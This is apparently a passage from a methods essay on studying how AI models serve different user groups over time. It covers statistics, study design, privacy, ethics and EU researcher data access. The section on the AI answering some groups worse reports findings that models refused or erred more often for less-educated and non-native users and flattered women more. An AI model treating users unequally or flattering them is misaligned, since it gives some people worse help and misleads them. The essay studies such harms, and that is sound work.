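When a study oversamples a small group, the overall estimate needs weights to restore each group's true share of users. Suppose that screen-reader users make up 10% of users, and that a new feature lowers their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations but raises everyone else's by 0.1. The true average effect is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.06. In a sample with 250 people from each group, the unweighted average is −0.10, which has the wrong sign. Counting each screen-reader user as 0.2 people and everyone else as 1.8 gives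 the correct +0.06. Researchers should still report the −0.3 separately, since the company could otherwise release the feature because the average is positive.

### Partial pooling

Some studies compare so many groups that a few will inevitably be small. An assistant might have users in 20 languages, for example. Estimating each language separately gives erratic results for the small ones, and combining them all assumes that language makes no difference. A multilevel model takes a middle course known as partial pooling, which moves each group's result towards the average of all the groups:

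group estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × average of all groups,

where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, which the model estimates from the data, and s is the standard error of the group's own result. The model's estimate for a group stays closer to that group's own result if the group has many members or if the true effects differ a lot across groups.

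Suppose that an update lowers approval by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and that τ is also 0.10. In the raw data, approval falls by 0.50 among both 400 Spanish speakers and 40 Welsh speakers. The standard errors are 0.10 and 0.32, so w is 0.50 for Spanish and 0.09 for Welsh. The model estimates a fall of 0.30 among the Spanish speakers and 0.14 among the Welsh speakers, because a large fall could easily occur by chance in such a small group.

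This makes the estimates more accurate on average across the 20 languages. But if the update really did lower Welsh speakers' approval by 0.50, the model would hide most of that drop, and small groups are often the ones researchers worry about most. It can help to include how much text in each language was available for training the AI, so that the model moves the Welsh result towards those of languages with similar amounts of text rather than towards an average dominated by Spanish and English. Researchers should also publish the raw results with their margins of error. A large fall in a small group is a good reason to recruit more of its members, whatever the model estimates. Partial pooling is of little use with only two or three groups, because that is too few to estimate how much groups usually differ.

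### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing ten groups with everyone else on four outcomes means 40 tests, enough to make at least one false alarm likely.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 would need a p-value below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. With two equal groups in the experiment of 500 people, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.50 to about 0.73.

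The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers report as significant. They rank the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, and count as significant every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. For example, if five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Only the first would be significant under the Bonferroni correction.

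The less strict method is suited to finding groups to study further. A company deciding whether to withdraw a feature from one group would want stronger evidence, ideally from a single comparison planned in advance. Neither method can correct for comparisons that researchers made but didn't report.

### What studies have found

Few comparisons of groups of AI users so far were clearly part of an advance plan:

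| Comparison | Result | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users aged 18 to 24 and all returning users | Capability fell by 0.27 and 0.09 points | No plan reported |
| Older and younger adults, a year after a five-week AI experiment | Problematic use was 0.24 points higher per standard deviation of age | Preregistered, but as an exploratory question |
| Character.AI users with small and large social networks | People with small networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship | No plan reported |
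| Pupils in Sierra Leone with strong and weak mathematics | Stronger pupils gained more from an AI tutor | Not stated, though the team preregistered the trial |
| Pupils in grades 7 and 8 in the same trial | Effects of −0.08 and +0.35 standard deviations | Yes, as a separate estimate for each grade |

The fall of 0.27 that Anthropic found among young people is probably in the overall capability score, although 凤凰网 reports it as the fall on a single question. 凤凰网 also says the fall was three times that in the whole sample. This fits the overall score, which fell by 0.09 in the whole sample. The average fall on the single question was 0.12, and three times that would be 0.36.

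The evidence that young people differed from other users may be weaker than it appears. If a tenth of the 624 returning users were aged 18 to 24, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7, capability among the others would have fallen by about 0.07. The gap between the groups would be 0.20, with a margin of error of ±0.18. That is barely significant, even before correcting for the comparison of several age groups. But the rest of the age pattern makes a chance result less likely. Capability also fell among 25- to 34-year-olds, and in interviews 25% of the youngest group described a skill that had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. In March, the youngest users also used AI less deliberately, scoring 3.54 out of 5, compared with 4.50 among people over 65.

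Suh and colleagues found more problematic use among older people. Of the nine characteristics they tested, including gender, education and loneliness, only age predicted it after correction. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the two studies measured different outcomes and only three of Suh and colleagues' 114 participants were aged 18 to 25. The age comparison is mostly between people in their thirties and people in their fifties. People who dropped out were also younger and more impulsive, so the young adults with the least control over their AI use may have been missing. The researchers rightly call the results for the other eight characteristics inconclusive, since a sample of 114 can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.26 or more.

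A much larger American survey by Perlis's team found a stronger association between AI use and depression in middle age. Harvard Kennedy School's summary reports that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, and that the figure was 50% among people aged 45 to 65. But depressed people may use AI more, especially in middle age. These studies don't support a general claim that AI is worse for the young or for the old.

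Among Character.AI users, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and more willing to confide in them. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this companionship made up for a lack of friends. If it did, the link between network size and wellbeing would be weaker among companionship users. The coefficient for that link was 0.49 among other users and 0.07 higher among companionship users (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.14 to +0.28). Even if the true difference were −0.14, companionship use would offset less than a third of the link.

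Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense chatbot use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing, but in the paper's own model, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. The coefficient was about 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, 0.25 for people with average networks, and 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Heavy users with few friends reported lower wellbeing than heavy users with many friends, but higher wellbeing than light users with equally few. These results don't show that heavy use improves wellbeing, because the survey took place only once.

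### Who gained from an AI tutor

The best experimental evidence on groups comes from schools. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The feature is designed to teach rather than just give answers, and pupils used it in pairs on a shared device. At the end of the trial, they scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils in ordinary lessons.

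The benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of mathematics attainment before the trial (95% confidence interval 0.074 to 0.315). A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would therefore gain about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started one below would gain about 0.06. The tutor probably did the weakest pupils little harm, but it left them further behind their classmates. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held them back. Reading scores did not predict who benefited, which is some evidence against the reading explanation, but most pupils read English so poorly that their scores may have varied too little to show a link.

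Grade may explain part of the result. The tutor seemed to help only eighth-graders, who probably started with higher scores because both grades took the same test. The researchers tested attainment and grade in separate models. Putting both in one model would show whether strong pupils gained more than weak pupils in the same grade. The apparent harm in grade 7 deserves little weight because it comes from only 16 classrooms, and the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty with so few.

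The trial also shows that the sample-size formula doesn't apply when researchers randomise whole classrooms. The standard error was 0.115 for the overall effect but only 0.093 for the difference between girls and boys. In a trial that randomised individual students, the standard error for the difference would be about twice that for the overall effect. An unusually good teacher raises the scores of a whole classroom, which makes the overall effect harder to estimate, but girls and boys in that classroom benefit alike, so the teacher's influence largely cancels out when they are compared. Even so, the effect on girls could have been anywhere from 0.10 smaller to 0.27 larger than the effect on boys, so a finding of "no significant difference by gender" doesn't rule out a gap as large as the whole benefit.

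### When the AI answers some groups worse

Groups may fare differently because the AI treats them differently. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on factual questions preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The models tended to do worse when the user had less education, spoke English less well or came from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

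Most people don't describe themselves to an AI model, but their writing gives clues about who they are. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in medically irrelevant ways, such as adding typing errors or hesitant language. The models' treatment recommendations became less accurate, and the errors tended to reduce the care patients would receive. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results give a reason to test current models but don't show how they perform.

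In real conversations with Claude in spring 2026, clearly flattering replies were about three times as common for women as for men. Measured per user, the gap was 6.1 percentage points, and it shrank to 2.3 points when Anthropic accounted for the type of conversation. Women talked to Claude more about their emotions, and men used it more for programming, which probably gives less occasion for flattery.

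Both figures are useful. The adjusted figure, 2.3 points, estimates how much more Claude flattered women than men in similar conversations. The unadjusted figure, 6.1 points, is how much more flattery women received overall. If flattery is harmful, it is harmful whatever the reason for it, so reporting only the adjusted figure would understate the problem for women.

To track such a gap across model versions, researchers can build groups into their fixed test prompts. They write each question once and make copies that differ only in one clue about the user, such as the language or the quality of the spelling. They send every copy to every new version. Suppose the error rates for native and non-native speakers are 10% and 14% with the old version, and 5% and 8% with the new one. Both groups get fewer wrong answers, and the gap narrows from 4 percentage points to 3. But non-native speakers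 used to get 1.4 times as many wrong answers as native speakers, and now get 1.6 times as many. Researchers should publish all four error rates, because a company could otherwise report only the comparison that makes its model look better.

They also need a lot of prompts. With 1,000 replies for each group and version, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about ±3.6 points, so a narrowing of 1 point would be undetectable. Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 13,000 replies for each group and version, or fewer if the copies of a question tend to succeed or fail together. That is feasible for an automated test, but making the prompts realistic is harder. Native speakers should check that a translated question is no more difficult than the original. They should also mark a sample of the replies, because an AI scorer may also be less accurate in some languages. With participants'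 consent, researchers could add real messages from each group, which contain clues that nobody would think to invent.

### Who is missing

Many studies of AI users recruit through Prolific or similar websites, and some admit only English speakers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, accepted only native speakers. Their sample included about 77 people over 50 and 58 non-binary people, and nobody under 18. Participants had to install a browser extension and download files to share their chats, and the researchers expect that this favoured people who were good with computers. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's sample consisted of active users who paid for Claude, so it provides little information about people who use only the free version.

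A panel of American adults can't show how AI affects teenagers. This omission is particularly serious because there is evidence that teenagers may be more sensitive to social media at certain ages. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that teenagers' use of chatbots varied considerably by country and gender, and that those in Brazil stood out for turning to AI for personal advice and social connection.

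Including a few members of a missing group may not solve the problem, because those who join an online panel are unusual. Spanish speakers on an English-language panel are bilingual, so they can switch to English when an assistant answers badly in Spanish. Blind people on such a panel have already found a way to use a website full of forms. Comparing them with other participants would probably understate the difficulties their groups face, and giving their answers more weight would magnify the error.

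Reaching the others requires different methods, such as recruiting through schools or disability organisations, interviewing by telephone, and writing questionnaires in each language with people who speak it. The Sierra Leone trial shows that this is feasible. Its pupils shared devices and most read English poorly, yet 92% of those who took the first test also took the last. The trial also shows how much staff time this can take, since the team stationed a monitor in each of the 12 schools throughout.

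## A worked design for a two-year study

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a widely used general-purpose assistant keeps serving people well over two years. The team will follow adults in one country, with extra attention to those who are aged 18 to 24, write to the assistant in a second language, or are lonely when they join. Earlier studies gave some reason to worry about each of these groups. Under-18s would need a separate study, with parental consent and recruitment through schools. The sizes, prices and thresholds are assumptions except where they come from a named study, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

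### What would count as serving a group worse

The team first writes down its estimands. Each compares one group with other users of the same assistant over 24 months:

| What the team measures | Difference that counts as worse |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to matched test prompts | The gap between the group's versions of the prompts and the standard ones widens by 2 percentage points |
| Considered approval (the main outcome) | The group's approval falls by 0.2 standard deviations more than other users' |
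| Loneliness and unaided skill | The group's scores worsen by 0.2 standard deviations more than other users' |

The comparisons cover everyone who used the assistant at least weekly in the month before recruitment, including people who later stop using it. The approval question therefore has to make sense to former users, so it should be worded "All things considered, has having this assistant been good for you?" rather than "How satisfied are you with it?", which makes sense only to current users.

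The threshold of 0.2 is a judgement. On a five-point question with a standard deviation of 1, it equals one person in five answering a point lower. The effect on loneliness of giving up AI assistants for two weeks is half as large, so a gap the size of that effect would not count as worse. Before fixing the threshold, the team should ask members of the three groups how large a loss would matter to them.

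If 400 people from a group and 400 other users finish the study, and their first and last answers correlate at 0.6, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.12. An estimate of −0.05 would rule out a gap of 0.2, so the team could report that the assistant was not serving the group materially worse. An estimate of −0.25 would count as worse. If the estimate were −0.15, the team should report that the group had fallen behind, but that the study could not determine whether the gap was as large as 0.2.

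The gap could stay at zero while everyone gets worse, so the panel also includes a comparison group of people who don't use AI assistants.

As an extra precaution for the lonely group, the team should select people with one survey and take their starting scores from another two weeks later. Some people who score high on the first survey are just having a bad week. Suppose the people selected average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for loneliness, and scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.7. Two weeks later they will average about 0.9. If the team used the selection score as the starting point, loneliness would seem to fall by 0.4 standard deviations even if the assistant had no effect.

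### How often to ask

The best gap between surveys depends on how long changes last. If people keep a share r of any deviation from one month to the next, instead of the 0.7 in the earlier example, the gap in months that gives the largest cross-lagged coefficient is

k = −1 ÷ ln(r).

| Outcome | Assumed share of a deviation that remains | Gap that gives the largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.5 after a day | 1.4 days |
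| Approval of the assistant | 0.7 after a month | 2.8 months |
| Loneliness | 0.8 after a month | 4.5 months |
| Unaided skill | 0.9 after a month | 9.5 months |

Surveys every six months are a good compromise for the slower outcomes but useless for mood. They would give 95% of the largest possible coefficient for loneliness, 91% for skill and 68% for approval. The shares in the table are guesses, so the team should first survey a couple of hundred people monthly to estimate them.

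The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that effects can appear at very different speeds. Participants formed a view of the AI as a friend or a tool within a week, and that view then settled. Their beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious shifted after a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking AI, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on those beliefs a month later. Relationship-seeking versions lifted mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more (out of 100) than relationship-avoiding ones, but had no discernible effect on emotional health at the end of the trial. A study needs both daily and monthly questions to detect a short-term lift like this without mistaking it for a lasting benefit.

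The main surveys take place at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. In each half-year, most users also spend two minutes answering questions every evening for two weeks. The team picks each person's two weeks at random, so that some people are answering daily questions at any given time. If the company replaces the model without warning, the team will have daily answers from just before and just after the change. With the numbers planned here, about 180 people would be answering at a time in the first half-year and 110 in the last, enough to detect only a large, sudden shift. A random quarter of users never receive the daily questions, so the team can check whether the questions themselves change people.

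Collecting each main survey should take weeks, not months. Zhang and colleagues took a year to collect their first survey of Character.AI users and about nine months to collect the second. The gap between a person's two surveys averaged 362 days, with a standard deviation of 88 days, so the results mix short gaps with long ones.

### How many people to recruit

To finish with enough people, the team needs to start with

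starting number = final number ÷ (share who return each time)^(number of follow-ups).

For 400 people in a group after four follow-ups:

| Share who return each time | People needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 95% | 491 |
| 85% | 766 |
| 75% | 1,264 |
| 61% (about 37% a year) | 2,922 |

The last row uses the yearly retention rate among Character.AI users. At that rate, the team would need to start with about 1,080 people to have 400 left after just one year.

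Planning for 85% is ambitious. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, 86.5% of people answered a follow-up one month after a single session with an AI, and the gap here is six months. But a team that holds postal addresses, phone numbers and the name of a relative should lose touch with far fewer people than the Character.AI study did.

The team recruits about 770 people for each of the three groups, plus 770 other users and 770 non-users, or 3,850 in all. After correcting for the three planned comparisons on the main outcome, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for unequal weights would reduce that chance somewhat.

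A probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, is the best way to include people who would never join a survey website. The team draws addresses at random and mails each a link to a three-minute questionnaire, with a paper version and translations. Suppose the rarest group makes up 10% of adults and 70% of its members agree to join. To recruit 770 of them, the team needs 770 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70) = 11,000 completed questionnaires. If 15% of households respond, the team must send about 73,000 letters. Respondents will still differ from nonrespondents, but the team will know whom it invited.

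The questionnaires should also identify more ordinary users than the panel needs. The team keeps about 2,200 of them in reserve and contacts a quarter at each later wave, expecting around 400 answers. This gives a fresh sample of people who were already users when the study began. At each wave, the team also recruits another 200 people with new letters to represent users who started later. Few people in reserve will belong to the rarest group, so this check works for users overall but not for that group.

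### A small trial inside the panel

To test whether the assistant itself affects people, the team invites the remaining 1,600 or so users to a trial after the 24-month survey. If half agree, the team randomly assigns 400 to give up AI assistants for four weeks and 400 to give them up for one day. Running the trial last keeps it from affecting the two-year comparisons.

If loneliness before and after the break correlates at 0.8, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations and about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found. The trial is far too small to compare the three groups with one another.

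An advantage of this trial over one that recruits strangers is that the team already has two years of data on everyone who refuses. If those people had been growing more attached to the assistant, the team can report that the trial provides little evidence about such users. The team should not invite anyone who needs the assistant in order to read, write or communicate.

Kirk and colleagues' trial is a good model for the measurements. The researchers asked participants questions after each session, a longer set each week, and health scales at the start and end. They paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and let people miss one session a week. Of those who had at least one session, 91.2% finished the month.

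### What it would cost

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the panel | 73,000 letters at $1.50 and 11,000 questionnaires at $10 | $220,000 |
| Main surveys | 14,300 completed surveys at $35 | $500,000 |
| Daily questions | 7,400 fortnights at $15 | $110,000 |
| Fresh samples | 1,600 people at $50 and 800 at $100 | $160,000 |
| Trial | 800 people at $125 | $100,000 |
| Test prompts, with human checks | Lump sum | $50,000 |
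| Secure data storage, ethics review and clinical cover | Lump sum | $275,000 |
| Staff | Four people for three years at $120,000 a year | $1,440,000 |
| Total | | $2,855,000 |

Half the budget goes to staff, so shortening the questionnaire saves little. Spending more to keep participants is probably worthwhile. If the panel lost people as fast as the Character.AI panel did, recruiting enough participants would cost about $840,000 instead of $220,000. The $620,000 difference would cover an extra $43 for every completed survey.

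A team with a third of this budget should drop two of the groups before it drops waves or fresh samples, because a precise answer about second-language users is more useful than three answers too vague to act on.

### Linking answers without exposing people

If a survey's anonymity prevents researchers from linking each person's answers over time, they can't measure how individuals change. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at an Italian software company about AI tools in July 2024 and February 2025. Twenty-seven people answered the first survey and 17 answered the second. Both surveys were anonymous and the answers weren't linked, so anywhere from none to all of the 17 could have answered both. The researchers compared the two groups as wholes, on the grounds that the respondents were demographically similar. But two people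 in the second survey had at least eight years' experience and nobody in the first did, so those two had either reached eight years between the surveys or not answered the first.

Leaving out names doesn't guarantee anonymity. The first Italian survey included only four women, and a colleague who saw one woman's age, experience and job could probably have guessed who she was.

Some studies ask people to create a code from facts such as their birthday and their mother's initials. If people have a 95% chance of giving each of four facts the same way both times, only about 81% of the codes will match, and careless or forgetful people will drop out of the analysis. Scrambling email addresses with a standard formula isn't safe, because anyone with a list of addresses could scramble them all and look for matches.

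The usual solution is to split the information between two offices. One holds names, addresses and a random number for each person, and sends the invitations. The other holds the answers and the numbers, but no names. Neither office alone can tell who gave which answers. The analysts publish nothing about any group of fewer than, say, ten people.

Linking usage logs is more delicate, because chats contain health problems, passwords and stories about friends who never agreed to take part. The team should keep the text on a secure server, score it there with classifiers, and give the analysts only the scores. If the company supplies the logs, it learns who is in the panel, because it has to know whose logs to release, but it doesn't learn what members answered.

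People should be able to take the surveys without sharing their logs, so the team asks for each permission separately, asks again about logs every year, and tells people how to withdraw. It then compares the survey answers of people who share logs with the answers of people who don't, because the logs will make the assistant look better than it is if only satisfied users share them.

### Registering the analysis in advance

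Before the first survey, the team publishes its estimands, thresholds, groups, statistical models, rules for missing answers, and the invariance tests a questionnaire must pass. This commits the team to a single definition of "lonely", for example. Kirk and colleagues registered their trials this way and noted where their analysis departed from the plan.

No plan written in January will anticipate every product released over the next two years. The team can amend the plan if it dates each change and makes it before looking at the results that the change affects. Analysts can also write and test their code on data with shuffled group labels, so that they find bugs without learning which group is doing badly.

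### When a participant is at risk

Some participants in a study of this size will report severe distress, so the team has to decide in advance which answers need a response, who responds and how quickly. If an answer suggests immediate danger, the survey could show a crisis line number at once, and a clinician could call within a day if the person has agreed to calls. If 2% of the 14,300 main surveys triggered a call, a clinician would make about three calls a week. A team that can't fund this follow-up shouldn't ask about suicidal thoughts.

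Logs are harder to monitor for emergencies, because if chats arrive once a month, a message from someone in crisis may be four weeks old before a classifier scores it. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would also raise 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The team should tell participants plainly that nobody is watching their chats for emergencies, and give them a way to ask for help directly.

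Kirk and colleagues, who supplied the AI themselves, put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers, but participants used it only for technical problems. Participants received educational material each week and an explanation of the research at the end, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. These results suggest that a month of conversations was safe for most volunteers, but people in crisis may close the page instead of pressing the button.

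Helping a participant may change their later answers, but the team should still help. It should offer the same help in every group and in both arms of the trial, and keep the participants who receive it in the analysis.

### When to report early

An independent committee would review the results every six months, so that the team doesn't wait two years to publish while people are exposed to a harm it already knows about. Testing for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of the four follow-ups would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 13%. Before the final survey, the committee would therefore require much stronger evidence, such as p < 0.001, as is common in medical trials.

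Some findings don't need to wait for the committee. If the test prompts show that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice in Polish but not in English, the team can confirm this in an afternoon. The team should tell the company and the regulator at once, and publish within a set time, perhaps 30 days, whether or not the company has fixed the fault.

The team should stop the trial early if a break from AI is clearly hurting people. Stopping the panel would not protect its members, who chose to use the assistant and would carry on using it. The team could reasonably hold back a small difference in approval to avoid influencing participants who might read about it, but not evidence of a serious harm.

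### Who runs the study

| | Company | Outside researchers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The company | Participants, who can donate their own | The company, which may share scores or totals |
| Who can keep people on an old model | The company | Nobody, unless the researchers supply the AI | The company, at the researchers' request |
| Who decides what to publish | The company | The researchers | Whoever the contract names |
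| Example | Anthropic's survey of Claude users | Zhang and colleagues | The ChatGPT studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab |

A joint study is probably the best choice, because only the company can provide complete logs, record every model version and keep a random group on an unchanged model. But the company has the most to lose from a bad result, so the contract should let the outside researchers publish without the company's approval. It should limit the company's review to privacy and factual errors, and set a deadline for that review. The outside researchers should also hold the participants' contact details, the survey answers and the full two years' funding, so that the panel can continue without the company's logs if the company withdraws after bad first-year results.

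Researchers without a company partner can ask participants to download and donate their chat histories. About a fifth of people in an earlier survey of Character.AI users shared their chats, while about three-quarters of those in the last survey of the ChatGPT deactivation experiment shared data. In a group of 400, those rates would give 84 to 295 sets of logs. With 84 in each of two groups, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Participants can delete embarrassing conversations before they share the rest.

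### Legal access to company data

European law may soon offer another route to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and made it the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties, which include giving researchers data, start in January 2027. The duties clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is uncertain whether they extend to ordinary chat, which matters much more for a study of loneliness or skill.

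The law distinguishes public data from non-public data. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* reports that a Berlin court has confirmed that researchers have a right to public data and can sue for it where they are based. This helps little in studying chatbots, because conversations are private. Researchers need official approval to get non-public data. Ohme and Seiling (2026) say in *Finally, Access* that this data can include logs of what people were shown. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU to apply, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, but their research has to concern risks there.

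The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, and publish their results free of charge. The project must concern "systemic risks", which include discrimination and serious harm to mental wellbeing. A gap between language groups or a rise in loneliness seems to fit, but a slow loss of coding skill fits less obviously. The regulator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days to decide, and can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment. Companies should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could help date changes in the AI.

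So far the route has produced applications but no data. In *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), one team recounts applying in late October 2025 and being rejected in February 2026 for failing five of seven points. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also among the first applicants, asked for data on Google's AI-written search summaries. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

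Bruns also reports that researchers have asked for records of companies' own A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. If a company assigned the versions at random, researchers could use these records to measure the effect of an update without running a new experiment. But they need a separate application for each platform, and even a successful one filed in January 2027 might not be approved until late April or May. A team that starts its panel in January should therefore collect donated chats starting with the first wave and treat any data it obtains through the legal process as an addition.
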